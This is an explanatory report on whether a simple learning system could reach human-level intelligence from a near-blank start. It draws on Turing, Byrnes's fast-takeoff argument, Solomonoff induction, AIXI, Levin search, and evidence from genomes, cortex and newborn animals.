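# Can an AI learn human-level intelligence from a near-blank start, and would it be wise?

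## The claim and its terms

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a machine with a child's mind and educating it until it had an adult's. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued about versions of that proposal ever since. The current version is that a fairly simple learning system with no stored knowledge of the world would reach human-level general intelligence if given enough experience and computation, and might do so quickly.

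That claim combines three questions that may have different answers: whether such learning is possible, how fast it would be, and what kind of mind it would produce. Someone could believe that a machine will one day teach itself everything a person knows, but still think the learning could take decades, or doubt that anyone should ask the machine for advice.

### Turing's child machine

Most readers remember Turing's 1950 paper for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Near the end, Turing proposed the child machine to save time and labour. He guessed that playing the game well would take no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years to fill that storage, even if they discarded nothing.

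Turing approached the problem by asking how an adult mind comes to be the way it is. He named three components: the initial state at birth, education, and other experience. Instead of writing the product of all three, a programmer could write only the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. How much work this saves depends on how much the initial state contains. Turing hoped it would contain little, and compared the child's brain to a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he also mentioned, without ruling it out, the opposite design, a child machine with a complete system of logic built in.

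Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. He proposed building one, teaching it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as the mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. But he expected the experimenter to go faster, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage and an experimenter need not wait for random mutations. Someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the experimenter being able to trace causes, and a few pages later Turing remarks that the teacher of a learning machine will often be very largely ignorant of what is going on inside it.

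Turing first proposed teaching the machine by reward and punishment. Whatever it did shortly before a punishment signal should become less likely to happen again, and whatever it did before a reward should become more likely. He had already tried this. Two years earlier, in the report *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), he had suggested that an infant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is an "unorganised machine", a collection of simple parts connected largely at random, which training then organises. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) describes how Turing tested the idea on a machine with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of the program, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing had no suitable computer, so people acted as the machines, following strict rules with pencil and paper. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching,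 and Turing called the result disappointing.

The 1950 paper explains why. If a teacher can communicate with a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of signals. A yes-or-no signal can at best halve the possibilities, so identifying one letter of the alphabet takes about five signals, and a poem of a thousand letters takes about five thousand. Turing pictured a child who has to discover the text of "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every wrong guess. He concluded that the machine also needs an "unemotional" channel, such as a language in which the teacher can give orders.

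As a first approximation, Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Parts of the computers of his day ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated this as a margin of safety to absorb losses of speed elsewhere, not as a reason to expect the machine to learn a thousand times faster.

### The argument in premises

Modern versions of the argument do draw a conclusion of that kind. A full recent statement comes from Steve Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in a machine's abilities). Byrnes is a physicist who turned to AI safety research. Without the details peculiar to him, the argument goes:

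1. A small learning procedure can be enough for human-level intelligence.
2. Experience supplies the rest, meaning all the knowledge and skill that nobody wrote into the machine.
3. A machine can get its experience faster than a person can.
4. So human-level ability could come soon after somebody finds the right procedure.

Byrnes cites people as evidence that a small procedure is enough. The design of the human brain must fit in a rather small genome, and that one design, without modification, produced farming, computers and rocket ships, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. Evidence about brains and genomes therefore bears directly on this premise. So does mathematical theory, which can establish whether a short program could in principle learn whatever there is to learn. Such a program might need an impossible amount of computation, however, while the brain is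 at least an example in which the necessary computation was carried out.

Studies of infants and experiments with machines that have no human examples to copy can help answer whether experience can supply the rest. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games from scratch and had to work its way up to the level of a skilled human. Two prominent researchers have founded companies on similar hopes. David Silver, a key contributor to AlphaZero, is betting on trial and error rather than internet text, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Richard Sutton's company wants to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

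Byrnes guesses that training a machine from a random start to the level of an adult human would take perhaps a couple of weeks on something like one consumer graphics processor. He bases this on his own views of what the brain computes, and most people in the field would find the hardware figure startlingly low. The training time is easier to accept, because twenty years of upbringing would shrink to about a week if Turing's factor of a thousand applied to all of it. But the factor applies only to what happens inside the machine. A simulated game can run as fast as the hardware allows, while a crop still takes a season to grow and a drug trial still takes years. Experiments with games and simulators are therefore good evidence about learning from simulated experience, but poor evidence about learning that has to wait for events in the outside world.

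Byrnes's boldest conclusion is that a system might go from seeming irrelevant to far outperforming people within two years, and that this might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He reasons that a learner that cannot copy human answers must make nearly all of its progress before it is useful for anything, and by then it needs little more than further training. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* replied that today's language models also have a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to get from there to the present systems. The commenter added that engineers can combine almost any new method with imitation of people, which would make it useful earlier and its progress more gradual.

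This objection seems right on one point, that a procedure can be short to write down but slow to get working. Byrnes replies that he cannot think of any bottleneck that would remain once the method clearly works. That is a weak reason for confidence. Earlier forecasts are relevant evidence here, because people who expected fast progress in the past could not always see their bottlenecks either. "Soon after" also leaves open when the discovery itself would happen. Byrnes estimates 5 to 25 years and says that nobody really knows.

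### What a learner has before it learns

Byrnes, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), distinguishes starting with no knowledge from starting with nothing. He defines a system as learning from scratch if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning. An empty flash drive fits the definition, because nobody can get useful information out of it until somebody has put some in.

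A neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, fits it too. What the network does depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Take a very small network that estimates the rent of a flat as *a* × floor area + *b* × distance from the station. The weights are *a* and *b*. If they start at random values, say −3 and 40, the estimates are nonsense, with large flats cheaper than small ones. The training procedure compares each estimate with the real rent and adjusts both weights slightly to reduce the error. Eventually *a* becomes positive and *b* most likely becomes negative. Large networks do the same with billions of weights.

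A blank slate would have no useful structure, and even the rent program is not one. Before it receives any data, somebody has chosen its formula, picked floor area and not front-door colour as an input, and written the rule for adjusting the formula. Such choices form its prior, which is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses before it receives data. Suppose a learner is given the numbers 2, 4, 8 and has to predict the next one. Doubling gives 16, while a rule that increases the gap by two each time gives 14. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so a preference for 16 must come from the learner's prior.

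According to Byrnes, the genome supplies the brain's learning algorithms, its architecture (a large-scale wiring diagram) and settings such as how fast each region learns. He thinks more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch in this sense. Psychologists who believe evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, such as Steven Pinker, would disagree.

Learning from scratch does not require the innate part to be small. Byrnes allows that the cortex could contain 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and still learn from scratch. Turing's notebook comparison was about size. He thought the initial state had to be simple compared with what the machine would later know, because somebody had to be able to program it. "Near-blank start" describes that idea better than "learning from scratch" does. Evidence that the cortex begins with random connections supports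 learning from scratch, but it does not settle whether the start is near-blank. Byrnes has a separate argument for a near-blank start. Humans worked out quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in the environment where their brains evolved, and he finds it hard to see how they could have done so without a learning method that relies on very general regularities, such as the tendency of patterns to recur.

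The reward is innate as well. Byrnes, in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), assigns it mainly to the brainstem and hypothalamus, which take up less than a tenth of the brain, work from birth and send signals to the parts that learn. The machine equivalent is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. A noughts-and-crosses program might start with random moves and score 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. After each win, the training procedure makes the moves of that game slightly more likely. If the programmer swaps the scores, the same procedure trains the program to lose. Byrnes gives the example of a single algorithm that can learn chess or Go, depending on its reward and its data.

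He also suspects that a general learner needs an innate drive of curiosity early on, and perhaps a push towards the right subjects. Without one, it might spend its time finding deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. If he is right, the person who writes the child machine has to write more than a learning rule, though possibly not much more.

### Experience, skill and the ability to learn

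Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also begin with random weights, so by this definition they learn from scratch too. They differ in the experience they learn from. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict human-written text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that "Paris" becomes more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights contain much of what people have written down. Byrnes believes that nearly all the power of these models comes from this imitation, that imitation is naturally limited by existing human knowledge, and that adding reinforcement learning afterwards will not turn the models into superhuman general intelligences. Many researchers disagree with him, and he estimates that more than 95 per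 cent of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to keep improving smoothly.

The dispute over near-blank starts is thus largely about learners that do not get their answers from a human record. A definition that ruled out all human contact would be too strict. Turing's child machine had a teacher, and Byrnes expects a brain-like machine to learn from people in the loose way people learn from each other, by asking when it does not understand.

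Sample efficiency is a measure of how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A person might become decent at a simple board game after 50 games of ten minutes each. A program that needs five million games is a hundred thousand times less sample-efficient. But if it plays a thousand games a second, it finishes in under an hour and a half, while the person needs more than eight hours. So a very inefficient learner can still learn quickly in a simulator. When each trial takes a week in the real world, five million trials are out of the question, and whether a learner can reach the same skill depends almost entirely on its sample efficiency.

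Capability is how well a system performs a task now, however it acquired the skill. It is distinct from the ability to acquire new skills. On the day a gifted linguist first hears Portuguese, a phrasebook would score higher than she would on a test of the language, but six months later she would be far ahead. Byrnes treats general intelligence as the ability to learn. He would not mind if a superintelligent machine knew nothing about cryptocurrency, so long as it could learn enough in a day to understand it better than any human expert.

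### Intelligence and wisdom

Suppose someone who has never kept books joins a small engineering firm, and within a week she has mastered its accounts and found an error that the auditors missed. Her skill with the accounts is a capability. Learning it so quickly is evidence of general intelligence, which here means the ability to acquire new skills and solve unfamiliar problems across many domains. The evidence is partial because accounting is only one domain. It would be much stronger if she then mastered the firm's contracts and its machine tools just as quickly.

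A month later the firm runs short of cash and cannot keep all its promises. She ranks them by what it would cost to break each one. The bank comes first because its loan has a penalty clause. A local haulier comes last. He had given the firm credit through a bad winter, and the founder once told him he would always have his money by the end of the month. That promise is in no contract and breaking it costs nothing this quarter, so she breaks it. Her arithmetic is correct, but when the next bad winter comes two years later, no haulier in town will give the firm credit.

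She lacked wisdom. Psychologists have elaborate theories of wisdom, but this report uses the word to mean good judgment about what to aim at and what to do when goals conflict, facts are uncertain and feedback is slow.

She may have made this mistake because she did not know what the haulier's trust was worth. Experience would then teach her, but bad winters come only every few years, however quick she is. Or she may have known and not cared, because she took this quarter's cash to be the whole goal. More experience would then only make her better at saving cash. What a reinforcement-learning machine cares about depends heavily on the reward somebody gave it, and the four-step argument has no premise about that reward. Byrnes, who accepts the argument, expects developers to end up with machines whose motives are radically unlike a human's unless they work to prevent it.

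## What mathematical theory says about a simple universal learner

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave a mathematical version of the idea that a small learning procedure can be enough. His method of prediction takes a few lines to define and would learn any pattern a computer can produce. No computer can run it, but it describes precisely what an ideal learner that starts with no knowledge of the world could achieve.

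### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's learner receives a string of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and has to predict the next bit. The string could encode anything, such as weather readings or a film. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) sets out the method, which goes like this:

1. Every hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string.
2. Before any data arrive, a program of length *l* bits gets the weight 2^−*l*, so each extra bit halves the weight.
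3. When a bit arrives, the learner drops every program that printed something else.
4. To predict the next bit, the learner compares the total weight of the surviving programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

A simplified example uses three programs with made-up lengths and ignores the infinitely many others. Program A has 10 bits and prints 010101 forever. Program B has 13 bits and prints 0101 followed by nothing but 1s. Program C has 8 bits and prints only 0s. At the start, C has the most weight, four times as much as A. If the string begins 0101, the second bit rules out C. A and B both match the string so far, but A has eight times B's weight, so the learner gives a probability of 8/9 to the next bit being 0. If it is 0, B is ruled out too.

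The weights follow from treating all programs alike. If someone writes a program by flipping a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular program of *l* bits is 2^−*l*, so a program one bit shorter is twice as likely. This produces a preference for simple explanations, usually known as Occam's razor, without a separate rule. The learner starts with no facts about the world, only a programming language and a rule for weighing programs, which is about as near to a blank start as anyone can define.

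### A limit on mistakes

The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Suppose an environment produces a fixed string and has a *K* of 1,000 bits. That is 125 bytes, or about two lines of text.

The shortest program for this string starts with a weight of 2^−1000 and keeps it, because it is always right. All the programs together start with a weight of at most 1. Suppose the learner always predicts the bit with more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was behind the wrong bit and is removed. The total can never fall below the weight of the correct program, so the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the string runs to a trillion bits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give the same limit of *K* errors.

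The learner could also guess at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. For this method, Marcus Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* puts the expected number of errors below *K* × ln 2 (about 0.693*K*) plus a constant that does not grow with *K*. For the 1,000-bit environment, the limit is about 693 errors plus that constant.

Many environments are partly random, so the best a learner can do is get the probabilities right. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.7 and the learner's estimate is 0.6, the squared error is 0.01. Solomonoff proved a limit on the expected sum of these squared errors over an endless run. As Hutter states it, the sum is less than ½ × ln 2 × *K*, or about 347 for a 1,000-bit environment. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a limit twice as large, but only because it also counts the equal error in the probability of a 0.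 A total of 347 would allow about 35,000 errors of the size in the example, after which every estimate would have to be exactly right.

We cannot tell from these limits when the errors will happen. The treatise gives the example of an environment that repeatedly shows the same complicated picture. The picture takes about a million bits to describe, so the overall limit is very high. But after one showing, the learner has nearly everything it needs, and a second theorem limits the remaining errors to nearly zero. That theorem replaces *K* with the length of the shortest program for the environment *given what the learner has already seen*. If the environment later changes to something unrelated, the earlier experience helps little.

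So the ideal learner needs little data only in relation to the complexity of its environment. If that complexity is a billion bits, the limit is hundreds of millions of errors. Nobody knows the *K* of the world people live in. The laws of physics may be short, but much of what an adult knows, such as which street has a bakery, can't be derived from a short program.

The guarantees are also weaker when only part of the data follows a pattern. In the string 00 11 00 00 11, every second bit repeats the one before it, while the others can be anything. The learner's error on the repeated bits tends to zero. But *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that for some patterns of this general kind, the errors on the predictable bits sum to infinity. The sum of their squares is finite, but the proven upper bound on it grows exponentially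 with the length of the program for the pattern. Everyday experience is surely more like these partly predictable strings, with regular parts mixed into a lot of noise.

### AIXI and universal intelligence

Hutter's AIXI, first described in 2000, acts as well as predicts. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that compute how an environment responds to actions, and simpler programs again get more weight. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments that fit its history, with distant rewards counting for less. It could learn chess without being told the rules if it had a board to act on, a reward for winning and enough games.

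Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence in 2007. As Leike and Hutter restate it, with the usual weights written out, the formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−*K*(ν) × *V*(π, ν)

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and ν is an environment. *V*(π, ν) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over all environments that a program can compute. An environment with a *K* of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, so an agent that raises its reward there from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.05 points. The same improvement in an environment of 10 bits adds only 0.0004 points.

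AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same weights as the measure. The measure fits the idea of general intelligence as success across many domains, but it scores the reward an agent obtains. François Chollet has instead proposed scoring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The measure also ignores what the rewards are for. An agent gets as much credit for succeeding in an environment that rewards cruelty as in an equally simple one that rewards kindness, so a high score is not evidence of wisdom.

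### Why every learner needs a prior

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, seems to rule out a universal learner. It applies to a learner that sees the correct labels of some inputs and must predict the rest, where the sets of inputs and possible labels are both finite. Every learner has the same expected error rate on the unseen inputs when we average over every possible assignment of labels to inputs, weighting each assignment equally. With two labels, that rate is one half.

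For example, half of all possible continuations of the bit string 0101 begin with 0 and half begin with 1. If all continuations are equally likely, a learner that has spotted the alternation does no better than one that ignores it or bets against it. Under the same assumption, the chance of drawing a black ball from an urn would still be one half even after 999 black balls in a row.

The usual reply is that the real world is not a uniform draw from all possible worlds. Such a draw would almost always produce noise, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. Real data are far more regular. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points to fractal compressors, which shrink images by finding patterns that repeat at different scales and work especially well on natural scenery. Solomonoff's method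 favours regular worlds because it treats all programs alike, rather than all strings.

This reply is convincing, but it assumes that the world will continue to be regular. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past regularity cannot prove future regularity without circular reasoning, and Solomonoff's mathematics does not change that. Still, anyone who plans for tomorrow already makes this assumption. The theorem therefore counts strongly against a completely blank slate, but only weakly against a near-blank start with a preference for simplicity.

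### When the prior goes wrong

How simple a pattern is depends on the programming language used to describe it. A pattern that takes 50 bits in one language may take 5,000 in another, and someone could design a language in which one particular encyclopaedia takes a single bit. The choice of language has a limited effect on a pure predictor. If a translator between two languages takes 100 bits, switching languages adds at most 100 bits to any program, and so at most 100 to the limit on mistakes.

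Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable behaviour, such as doing nothing, they construct a language that makes AIXI almost certain that it will receive zero reward for ever if it does anything else. As long as AIXI does nothing, this imagined world looks exactly like the ordinary mixture of worlds, so no observation can count against it. If AIXI starts out 99 per cent sure of the threat, it stays 99 per cent sure and expects less than 0.01 from any other action. It keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than that from doing nothing.

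The distortion needed is tiny. In this example, the paper's formula gives about seven extra bits to run an ordinary program in the bad language. Those bits would cause a predictor to make about seven more mistakes, but they can make AIXI act badly for its whole lifetime. This is because a predictor sees the next bit even when its prediction is wrong, while an agent's beliefs affect what it observes.

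A Legg–Hutter score therefore depends on the language. Under some languages AIXI scores close to the minimum, and under some the policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. One can object that nobody would build a machine with such a language. Leike and Hutter agree that their languages are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests requiring a short translator to an agreed reference language, but notes that nobody has agreed on one.

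A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter describe a version, due to Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever the language. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a chemical plant. A short learning rule with the wrong prior can leave an agent permanently ignorant, which gives some support to Byrnes's suspicion that a general learner needs innate curiosity.

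### Why no computer can run it

Solomonoff's learner needs the next output of every program. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and no general method can tell whether such a program will eventually print a bit or never will. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding up their weights. The totals approach the right values from below, but no one can tell at any point how close they are.

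The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor, however clever, can learn every computable pattern. For any predictor that a computer can run, a programmer can write a second program that runs the predictor on the string so far and prints the opposite of the bit it predicts. The resulting string is computable, but the predictor gets every bit of it wrong.

This diagonal argument is awkward for near-blank starts because it shows that every simple predictor fails on some simple string. The second program, which generates that string, consists of a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines, so it is hardly longer than the predictor.

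Solomonoff's own learner escapes Putnam's diagonal argument because it is not computable. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg concluded that this does not save the idea of a universal learning machine, and that the argument ultimately defeats the proposal. One difficulty is that the learner's predictions are ratios of weights. A computer can approach the weights from below, but Hutter notes that it cannot do the same for the ratios.

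These problems don't arise for a machine that predicts the weather, because the weather doesn't contain a copy of the machine and do the opposite of what it predicts. Other intelligent agents might do something similar. A poker player, for example, tries to work out what you will do and acts on it, while you do the same to him. AIXI handles such situations badly because it treats itself as standing outside the world it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. These agents' beliefs converge on the truth if their hypotheses include the actual universe, with the agents and their learning in it. To meet that condition, the paper uses reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.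 A real learner may never meet the condition, particularly if, as the big world hypothesis holds, the world is always far larger than anything a learner can represent. Convergence alone also puts no limit on how long the learning takes.

Engineers can only approximate the ideal learner, for example by training a neural network on the output of a vast number of random programs. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study how much a small imperfection matters, measured by η (eta), the number of bits by which the network's total prediction loss exceeds the ideal learner's. The extra squared error is at most about 0.7 × η when averaged over all environments, with simple ones counting most, but it can be of the order of η × 2^*K* in a single environment. If *K* is 1,000 bits, 2^*K* has 302 digits, so the guarantee for that environment is useless even if η is a millionth of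 a bit.

In the worst case, a network predicts perfectly except after one very unlikely opening. This hardly affects its average performance, because the opening almost never occurs. But in an environment that always begins that way, the network may guess blindly for an enormous number of steps. The paper is a preprint, and AI tools helped to develop and draft all its proofs, which Li and Teng checked and revised. If the results hold, they support a cautious view of learners that do well on average. The paper's proposed remedy is to give important but rare environments a larger share of the training. Somebody must know which environments are important, so this moves the learner a step away from a near-blank start.

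### Paying in time

For some problems, such as proving a theorem or writing a program that passes a set of tests, a computer can check an answer easily even though finding one is hard. The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a universal method for such problems in the 1970s. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives a program of *l* bits about 2^−*l* of the computing time, and checks every answer that comes out. Unlike Solomonoff's learner, it runs on an ordinary computer.

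*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives the guarantee as *T*(search) ≤ 2^*l* × *T*(best), where *T*(best) is the running time of the best program for the task and *l* is that program's length in bits. The search needs no training data. If the best program is 20 bits long and takes one second to run, the search takes up to 12 days. If it is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, and also takes one second, the limit is roughly 4 × 10^22 years, more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

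Solomonoff's learner needs very little data because it can use unlimited computation. Levin search uses finite computation but takes far too long to find any but the shortest programs. A practical learner has to save time, which it can do by using what it learned from earlier problems.

Achille and Soatto put a number on the saving. The logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution. Roughly speaking, each bit of shared information halves the search time. If earlier experience supplies 80 of the 100 bits in the example, the time falls from 4 × 10^22 years to 12 days.​

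Time saved seems a more useful measure of the value of experience than the number of mistakes, because when answers can be checked, the only question is how long the search takes.

A second theorem in the paper limits the speed-up to a factor of 2^*K*, where *K* is the complexity in bits of the process that produced the training data. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most when the data come from a complex source, although a simple source is easier to predict. The limit is often very high, since a 1,000-bit source allows a factor of 2^1000. It is also hard to apply to a program that learns from games against copies of itself. The games follow from short rules and some random choices, so they contain little useful information by this measure. A record of them can still save a great deal of calculation, but Kolmogorov complexity does not reflect this saving because it measures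 a program's length and not its running time.

Achille and Soatto also derive a formula for how the speed-up grows with the amount of training data. It relies on the conjecture that two long stretches of human-written text share more and more information as they get longer. The experience of a learner without human examples may or may not have this property.

They also warn that a very large system, given enough computation and a reward signal, can solve problems by brute force and learn nothing it could use elsewhere. They call such systems savants and recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation.

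Faster hardware does little for a blind search. Turing estimated that electronic parts were about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but that speedup would let the search reach programs only about ten bits longer in the same time, because 2^10 is about a thousand. Ten more bits of useful knowledge, built in or learned, would save as much search. Theory can establish that a short procedure could in principle learn any computable regularity, and would need few observations if the environment were simple, but it does not determine how long a real machine would take. That depends on how much of the solution the machine would have to find by search, and no theorem gives that amount for the real world.

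## Evidence from brains, genomes and infants

No theorem gives the amount of searching a learner would need in the real world, but people do develop human-level intelligence from a small seed, and they are the only known case. The seed is a fertilised cell, and it is easy to calculate how much information its genome could hold.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and so takes 2 bits, which means the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares that capacity to about an hour of streaming video.

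A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. Listing every synapse would require identifying the neuron at the far end of each one, which takes about 37 bits with 100 billion neurons to choose from. The full list would take up 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes, which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Recording the strength of each connection would take even more.

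A small animal's genome has room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a full table of which neuron connects to which takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome could hold 200 million. The human genome is only about thirty times as large as the worm's, but the human brain has more than 300 million times as many neurons, so the genome is too small to specify every synapse. Since the brain stores most of what it learns in its synapses, the genome cannot contain what an adult knows.

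The calculation rules out a genome that lists every connection, but a short rule can specify a large number of them. For example, a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours can wire up a grid of any size. Zador gives a more interesting example, an instruction to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays it best. This instruction fits in a sentence and specifies a superb player, although carrying it out takes an enormous amount of computation. So a small genome could still give a newborn strong priors, or even complete skills.

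The genome's 775 megabytes is not especially small for a program. The interpreter that runs the programming language Python takes about one megabyte, according to a dialogue by Azerbayev (2022). Much of the genome has to build livers and keep cells running, but that still leaves room to specify a lot of machinery in the brain.

By Zador's estimate, evolution also used the life experience of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years to produce this code. The two characters in Azerbayev's dialogue disagree about whether people could find the algorithm with less effort. Gottfried gives a 95 per cent chance that scientists could work out an equivalent from first principles. Edmund gives 1 per cent and points out that physicists believe in a neat theory of everything and still haven't found it. The numbers are only illustrations, but Edmund's doubt is reasonable. Although the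 genome is good evidence that a fairly small procedure can be enough for human-level intelligence, it is almost no evidence that the procedure is easy to find.

### Evolved modules or a general learner

Researchers disagree about what evolution put into those megabytes. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, think the mind is made up of many specialised programs, such as those for recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. On this view, called the evolved modularity hypothesis, learning mostly adjusts existing programs.

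Jacob Cannell argues for nearly the opposite in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He thinks a newborn has a general learning algorithm, a reward system, a rough brain layout and a small library of simple circuits, and has to learn everything else important. The innate part would take very few bits compared with what the brain later learns, so this is a near-blank start.

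Evolutionary reasoning alone doesn't settle whether brains rely more on inborn programs or on general learning. Cannell accepts that an animal gains a lot from having useful programs ready at birth. But cells use energy to copy every extra bit of genome, and short programs are exponentially easier for evolution to find. He thinks these considerations favour the general learner, though he admits they are hard to quantify.

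From one person to the next, the same areas of the cortex are found in the same places and do the same jobs. Built-in modules could explain this, but so could a general learner. If the nerves from the eyes always led to the same area, that area would always learn to see. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change the inputs.

In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Cannell reports that this auditory cortex developed the edge-detecting features typical of visual cortex and began to process vision, though not quite as well as normal visual cortex. The crude surgery may explain the shortfall, or auditory cortex may be innately a little less suited to vision.

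A similar change happens without surgery in some blind people, who find their way by listening to the echoes of clicks. Brain scans by Thaler and colleagues in 2011 showed that these people process the echoes mainly in what would be visual cortex in a sighted person. It is hard to see why an evolved program for sight would process echoes. A defender of modules could say that the program is for the layout of space, which both light and echoes reveal. The ferrets are harder to explain that way, since the cortex that took over their vision normally serves hearing.

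Both results fit an older observation by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle that the cortex has a similar structure throughout. Adult cortex handles vision, speech, movement and planning. Building on Mountcastle's observation, Byrnes argues that if every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm, the parts must do different things because they have learned different things. He adds that six-layered cortex changes gradually into an older type with three layers, which would be odd if the two types ran unrelated algorithms.

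But "more or less the same" allows for a lot of variation. One study distinguishes 180 areas of human cortex, and Byrnes admits that the layout and settings could be fairly complicated. The evidence from cortex therefore supports a general learning algorithm better than it supports a very simple start.

### The part that learns and the part that steers

Byrnes thinks that part of the brain, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch, while the brainstem and hypothalamus steer it. The steering part also has to produce all the useful behaviour that an animal shows before it has learned anything. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

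The two parts can also produce a behaviour together. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one but contains no instructions for singing. The learning part tries sounds and keeps the ones that score well. Most people would reasonably call the resulting song innate, but the bird had to learn to sing it.

If the theory is right, a newborn's cortex should do nothing useful at first. Blumberg and Adolph claimed in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and that this control emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. Byrnes also points to the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells. He finds it hard to imagine that a genome of less than a gigabyte specifies exactly which cells each one connects to, and thinks they connect to nearby inputs at random. If so, the rest of the cerebellum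 must learn what their signals mean before it can use them.

He says, however, that most of his confidence comes from years of assuming the theory is true, using it to explain facts about psychology, and repeatedly finding explanations that satisfy him. This is weak evidence for anyone else, because an inventive person can often find satisfying explanations from a false assumption. The findings on newborns are better evidence, but Blumberg and Adolph's claim is about movement and leaves open what a newborn's cortex might perceive.

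### What animals know at birth

In her theory of core knowledge, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposes that infants start life with a few specialised systems, including one for representing and tracking objects, in addition to reflexes and a good learning algorithm. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) write in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* that nativist theories of this kind assume newborns need rich innate structure to learn to see, because their visual experience is sparse and noisy.

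Experiments with infants are hard to interpret. For decades researchers have argued over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue or stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. Even when a behaviour is real, the baby may have learned it. Byrnes calculates that a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn. His theory is also compatible with innate skills that come from the brainstem, so it is hard to refute by watching babies without also finding out which part of the brain is responsible.

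Zador focuses on animals with very little time to learn. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever learning.

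His explanation is about survival. Two species might be equally capable as adults, but one reaches 98 per cent of its adult performance at birth, while the other reaches 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. More of the first species will live to reproduce, and they can do so sooner. Learning helps when the world varies too much for a fixed answer. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to find out for itself where the local fruit grows.

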